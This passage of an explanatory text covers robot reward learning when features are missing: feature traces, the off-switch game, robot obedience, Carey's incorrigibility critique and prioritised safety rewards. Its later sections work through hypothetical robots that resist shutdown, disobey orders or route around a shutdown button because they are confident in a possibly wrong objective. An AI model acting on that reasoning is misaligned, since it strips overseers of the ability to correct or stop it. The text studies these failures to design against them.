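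Stacking therefore needs candidates whose errors partly cancel, and enough data to set the weights. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive performance were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Nold and colleagues checked stacked models of pupils' reading scores separately within groups of pupils, because a combination can predict well overall but badly for one group.

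Stacking would not have helped the robot that saw someone choose option D 20 times out of 20. With β at 1, the robot's two objectives gave D probabilities of 11.4% and 9.5%, so no weighted average of them could exceed 11.4%. Even a combination that predicted her choices well could be wrong about what she wants.

### Responding to a push that makes no sense

Once a low β has warned the robot that it can't explain a push, it has at least four options.

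| Response | What it needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the push | An original plan that does no harm | Repeating what the person tried to stop |
| Ask what she meant | Someone free to answer, and a question that goes beyond the known features | Interrupting her over every clumsy push |
| Fall back on a default, such as stopping or obeying | A default that is safe in this situation | Stopping on a motorway, or obeying a child |
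| Learn the missing feature | Her time, and sensors that register the feature | Learning something other than what she meant |

In the live test described earlier, a robot that largely ignored unexplained pushes did better than one that learned the wrong lessons from them. But a robot can also obey a push without learning from it. For example, a person might shove aside a robot arm carrying hot coffee because a child has run up. If the robot has no feature for distance from people and treats the push as noise, it will return to its planned path and carry the coffee over the child.

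Suppose that 80% of unexplained pushes are accidents and the other 20% have a good reason that the robot can't represent. Suppose also that obeying an accidental push causes a short delay, with a loss of 1 unit, and that ignoring a justified push causes a loss of 50. The average loss per unexplained push is then 0.8 units if the robot obeys them all and 10 if it ignores them all. Ignoring them all is better only if fewer than about 2% have a good reason.

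The robot can't do this calculation itself, because none of the objectives it considers includes the harm to the child. Under all of them, ignoring the push does no harm. A designer has to decide in advance that an unexplained push may be important. The danger is that the robot will treat a push that gives no information about its listed objectives as giving no information at all.

### Learning the missing feature from the person

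In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, when a robot can't explain a person's push, it asks her for feature traces. To give one, she moves the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

The robot trains a small neural network to turn the positions of its joints and nearby objects into a number between 0 and 1. It assumes the number should fall along each trace, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to allow for small errors in the person's movements. Every pair of points on a trace provides a comparison, so a trace with 39 points, the average in the experiments, provides 741. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

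Bobu and colleagues compared the method with traces to an alternative in which people give full demonstrations and a neural network learns what matters. They tested both on a real arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing, and measured the error of the learned reward at 10,000 arm positions. The method with traces was more accurate at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more points, 61 on average. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters, and it mostly shows good positions, whereas a trace also shows bad ones.

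Twelve people new to the method then taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than untrained ones. They were not significantly different from features taught by experts (p = 0.0964), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. Rewards built from the users' features were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

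All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. So the study doesn't show whether someone who has just pushed the arm can work out what the robot is missing and then teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* suggests that people might struggle with something as abstract as comfort. The network's only inputs are also positions or angles, so no number of traces could teach it that the arm is too noisy. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the method to teaching before the robot starts work. People first teach each feature separately and then demonstrate how to combine them.

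### Why a robot might see no value in correction

All of these responses assume that the robot will accept correction, but a robot that maximises expected reward may have no reason to. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it from her behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such a robot can have a reason to let her switch it off, because it learns about the reward from her decision.

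Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who will switch the robot off if the plan is bad is worth 6. Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10. Going ahead is worth 10, and waiting is worth 9.9 if the person stops a good plan by mistake 1% of the time. The robot therefore expects to do better by preventing the person from stopping it. The calculation is the same whether the robot's certainty is justified or comes from a wrong objective.

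More generally, information has value to the robot only if it could change which action the robot expects to be best. If every hypothesis on its list ranks the same action first, no order can change that, so the robot sees no reason to obey even if every hypothesis is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a robot of this kind shuts down when it should. These conditions include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what she has observed. The second condition fails if she has seen a child and the robot can't represent one.

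### Obedience with features missing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the person's preferences from her orders so far, and decides whether to obey. If its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her.

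They also proved that such a robot never follows an order to do something that isn't the best option under any hypothesis on its list. For example, a coffee machine might score drinks by a weighted sum of their strength and sweetness. It can make a weak, unsweetened coffee, a strong, sweet one, or one halfway between on both counts. The halfway coffee's score is always midway between the other two, so it can never be the highest. The machine would therefore never make it, even for someone who likes medium coffee and orders it every morning.

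In simulations with ten actions and randomly chosen features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with only the relevant features, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

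The robot can also check whether its list is adequate. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had received. If the list is adequate, a robot that uses the hypothesis with the highest likelihood should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is too low, it keeps obeying permanently. The robot with this check did better than the one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. This is a model check with a test statistic, a threshold and a safe response chosen in advance, although obeying is only as safe as the orders themselves.

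### A reward function with the wrong sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that this relies too heavily on the robot's own model. In his main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot doesn't know the person's preferences, but it prefers the risky action either way, so it ignores her orders. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, enough to make the average result negative whatever she does.

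Adding a shutdown button after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey that order either. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the button, it will, and the average is negative again.

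Designers could try to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by rewarding the robot for shutting down. Carey shows that if the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the result depends on trivial details. The robot avoids the button if doing so brings a slight gain, such as reusing the button's parts, but not if doing so leaves it slightly worse off.

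Carey also gives a case that the ten-order check misses. Suppose a programming error makes the robot record two different actions as the same one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. For example, it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

### Would a broader prior be enough?

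Defenders of assistance games can reply that Carey's robot resists only because its prior leaves out sign errors. Suppose the faulty robot gave a sign error a 10% probability, and assumed that a person choosing between two orders gives the wrong one 0.5% of the time. An order to take the safe action would then raise the probability that the risky action is worth −50 from 5% to about 91%. The robot would estimate the risky action's average value at about −43, and obey.

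If the robot assigned a sign error a probability of one in a million, it would take three such orders, provided the robot treated each as independent evidence. By then the robot might already have acted. If it assigned a probability of zero, no number of orders would be enough.

The reply is correct within limits, and the simulations with extra features support it. Carey answers that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, since an error in its prior, its discount rate or its list of actions could cause the same trouble as the sign error. Reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations that are also free of serious mistakes. The broader prior also has to include the truth, or the robot will become less willing to defer as it grows confident in a wrong objective.

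The two papers differ partly over what obedience is for. These robots defer only when they expect deferring to be useful, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is a feature or a bug. For a coffee machine with a good model, it may well be a feature. But a shutdown button is for cases where the model has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the model. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to disable the module. He thinks this design is feasible but doesn't build it.

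*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can guarantee that a robot will accept correction in every environment of a certain kind, including ones where the robot can tamper with its own reward. It proposes a related approach, which uses separate reward functions in a strict order of priority. Those that protect the off switch and rule out catastrophic actions come before the one for the task, so no error in the task reward, however large, can outweigh the off switch. But the robot still has to recognise a shutdown order, and Carey's robot that confused two actions would fail to do so.
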